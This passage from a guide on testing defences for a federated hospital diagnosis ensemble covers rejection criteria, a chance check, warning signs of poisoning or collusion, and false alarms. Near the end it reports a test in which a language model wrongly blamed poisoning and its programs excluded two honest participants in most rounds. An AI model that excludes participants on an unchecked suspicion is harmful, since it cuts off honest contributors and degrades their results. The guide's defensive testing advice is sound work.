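The operator should write down the limits before running the test, or it will be tempted to accept whatever result it gets. A group of hospitals might reject a defence if any of these is true:

- It lowers accuracy by more than 1 point when everyone is honest.
- Recall for a protected disease falls below 75% under any attack in the threat model.
- It withholds more answers than the doctors have time to review.
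- It excludes the only hospital that recognises a certain disease.
- Its accuracy under the worst attack is no better than the plain average's.

The numbers will differ between ensembles, but a good result on one measure shouldn't make up for failing another. Otherwise, Krum would pass because the attackers' weight is low.

A small difference in accuracy between the defence and the plain average may be due to chance. The operator can check this by counting the examples that only one of the two rules gets right. Suppose only the defence is right on 30 examples and only the plain average is right on 18. The defence leads by 12, but chance typically produces a difference of about √(30 + 18), or 7. A lead should be at least twice that, about 14, before the operator relies on it, so this test has not shown that the defence helps.

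If the defence fails a test, the operator can change the settings, but must then test them on new examples, because they may suit only the old examples. The operator can also narrow the threat model, for instance to a single dishonest hospital, and tell the doctors about the change.

### What to watch in operation

A successful test applies only to the participants and models that took part. The operator should repeat it when a hospital joins, leaves or replaces its model. Between tests, it can compare the ensemble's answers with confirmed diagnoses, although these may arrive weeks later. Other signs appear sooner, but all of them can have innocent causes:

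| Warning sign | Possible attack | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| One participant's accuracy falls | Flipped labels | New scanner, software fault, miscoded records |
| One participant often disagrees with the rest | False predictions | A specialist, or patients unlike the others' |
| The server withholds more answers | Blocking | Harder cases, a new disease, a missing participant |
| The ensemble reports a disease less often | Hiding that disease | Fewer cases, or a change in who gets tested |
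| Confidence rises but accuracy doesn't | Sharpened submissions | A new, overconfident model |
| A participant's weight reaches the cap | Exaggerated reports | A better model or more data |
| Two participants make the same mistakes | Collusion | The same supplier or training data |

False alarms will be common. If the server checks 20 honest hospitals every week and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the operator should expect about one false alarm a week. Automatically excluding every hospital that triggers an alarm would soon remove honest ones, starting with the most unusual.

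This happened in another FedReason test, in which the participants trained models of different sizes and nobody was malicious. The language model found that two participants' updates made the shared model less likely to predict one class, and wrongly attributed this to poisoning, when in fact neither participant had any images of that class. Its programs excluded both in 36 of the last 40 rounds. The exclusion raised the class's accuracy on the server's test images because the server tested only the full-size model. The two participants had trained a half-size version, whose accuracy was about 53% in three checks while they were excluded and 58% and 63% in two checks while they were not.

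The operator should therefore respond to a warning by first checking what caused it. It can ask whether the hospital has changed its scanner or model, test the hospital's model on new labelled cases, and recalculate recent answers without the hospital's submissions. If lives depend on those answers, the server can meanwhile send a doctor the cases in which the hospital's submissions decided the answer. If the operator excludes the hospital, it should rerun the test plan with the remaining participants, because their weights and the ensemble's ability to recognise rare diseases will have changed.
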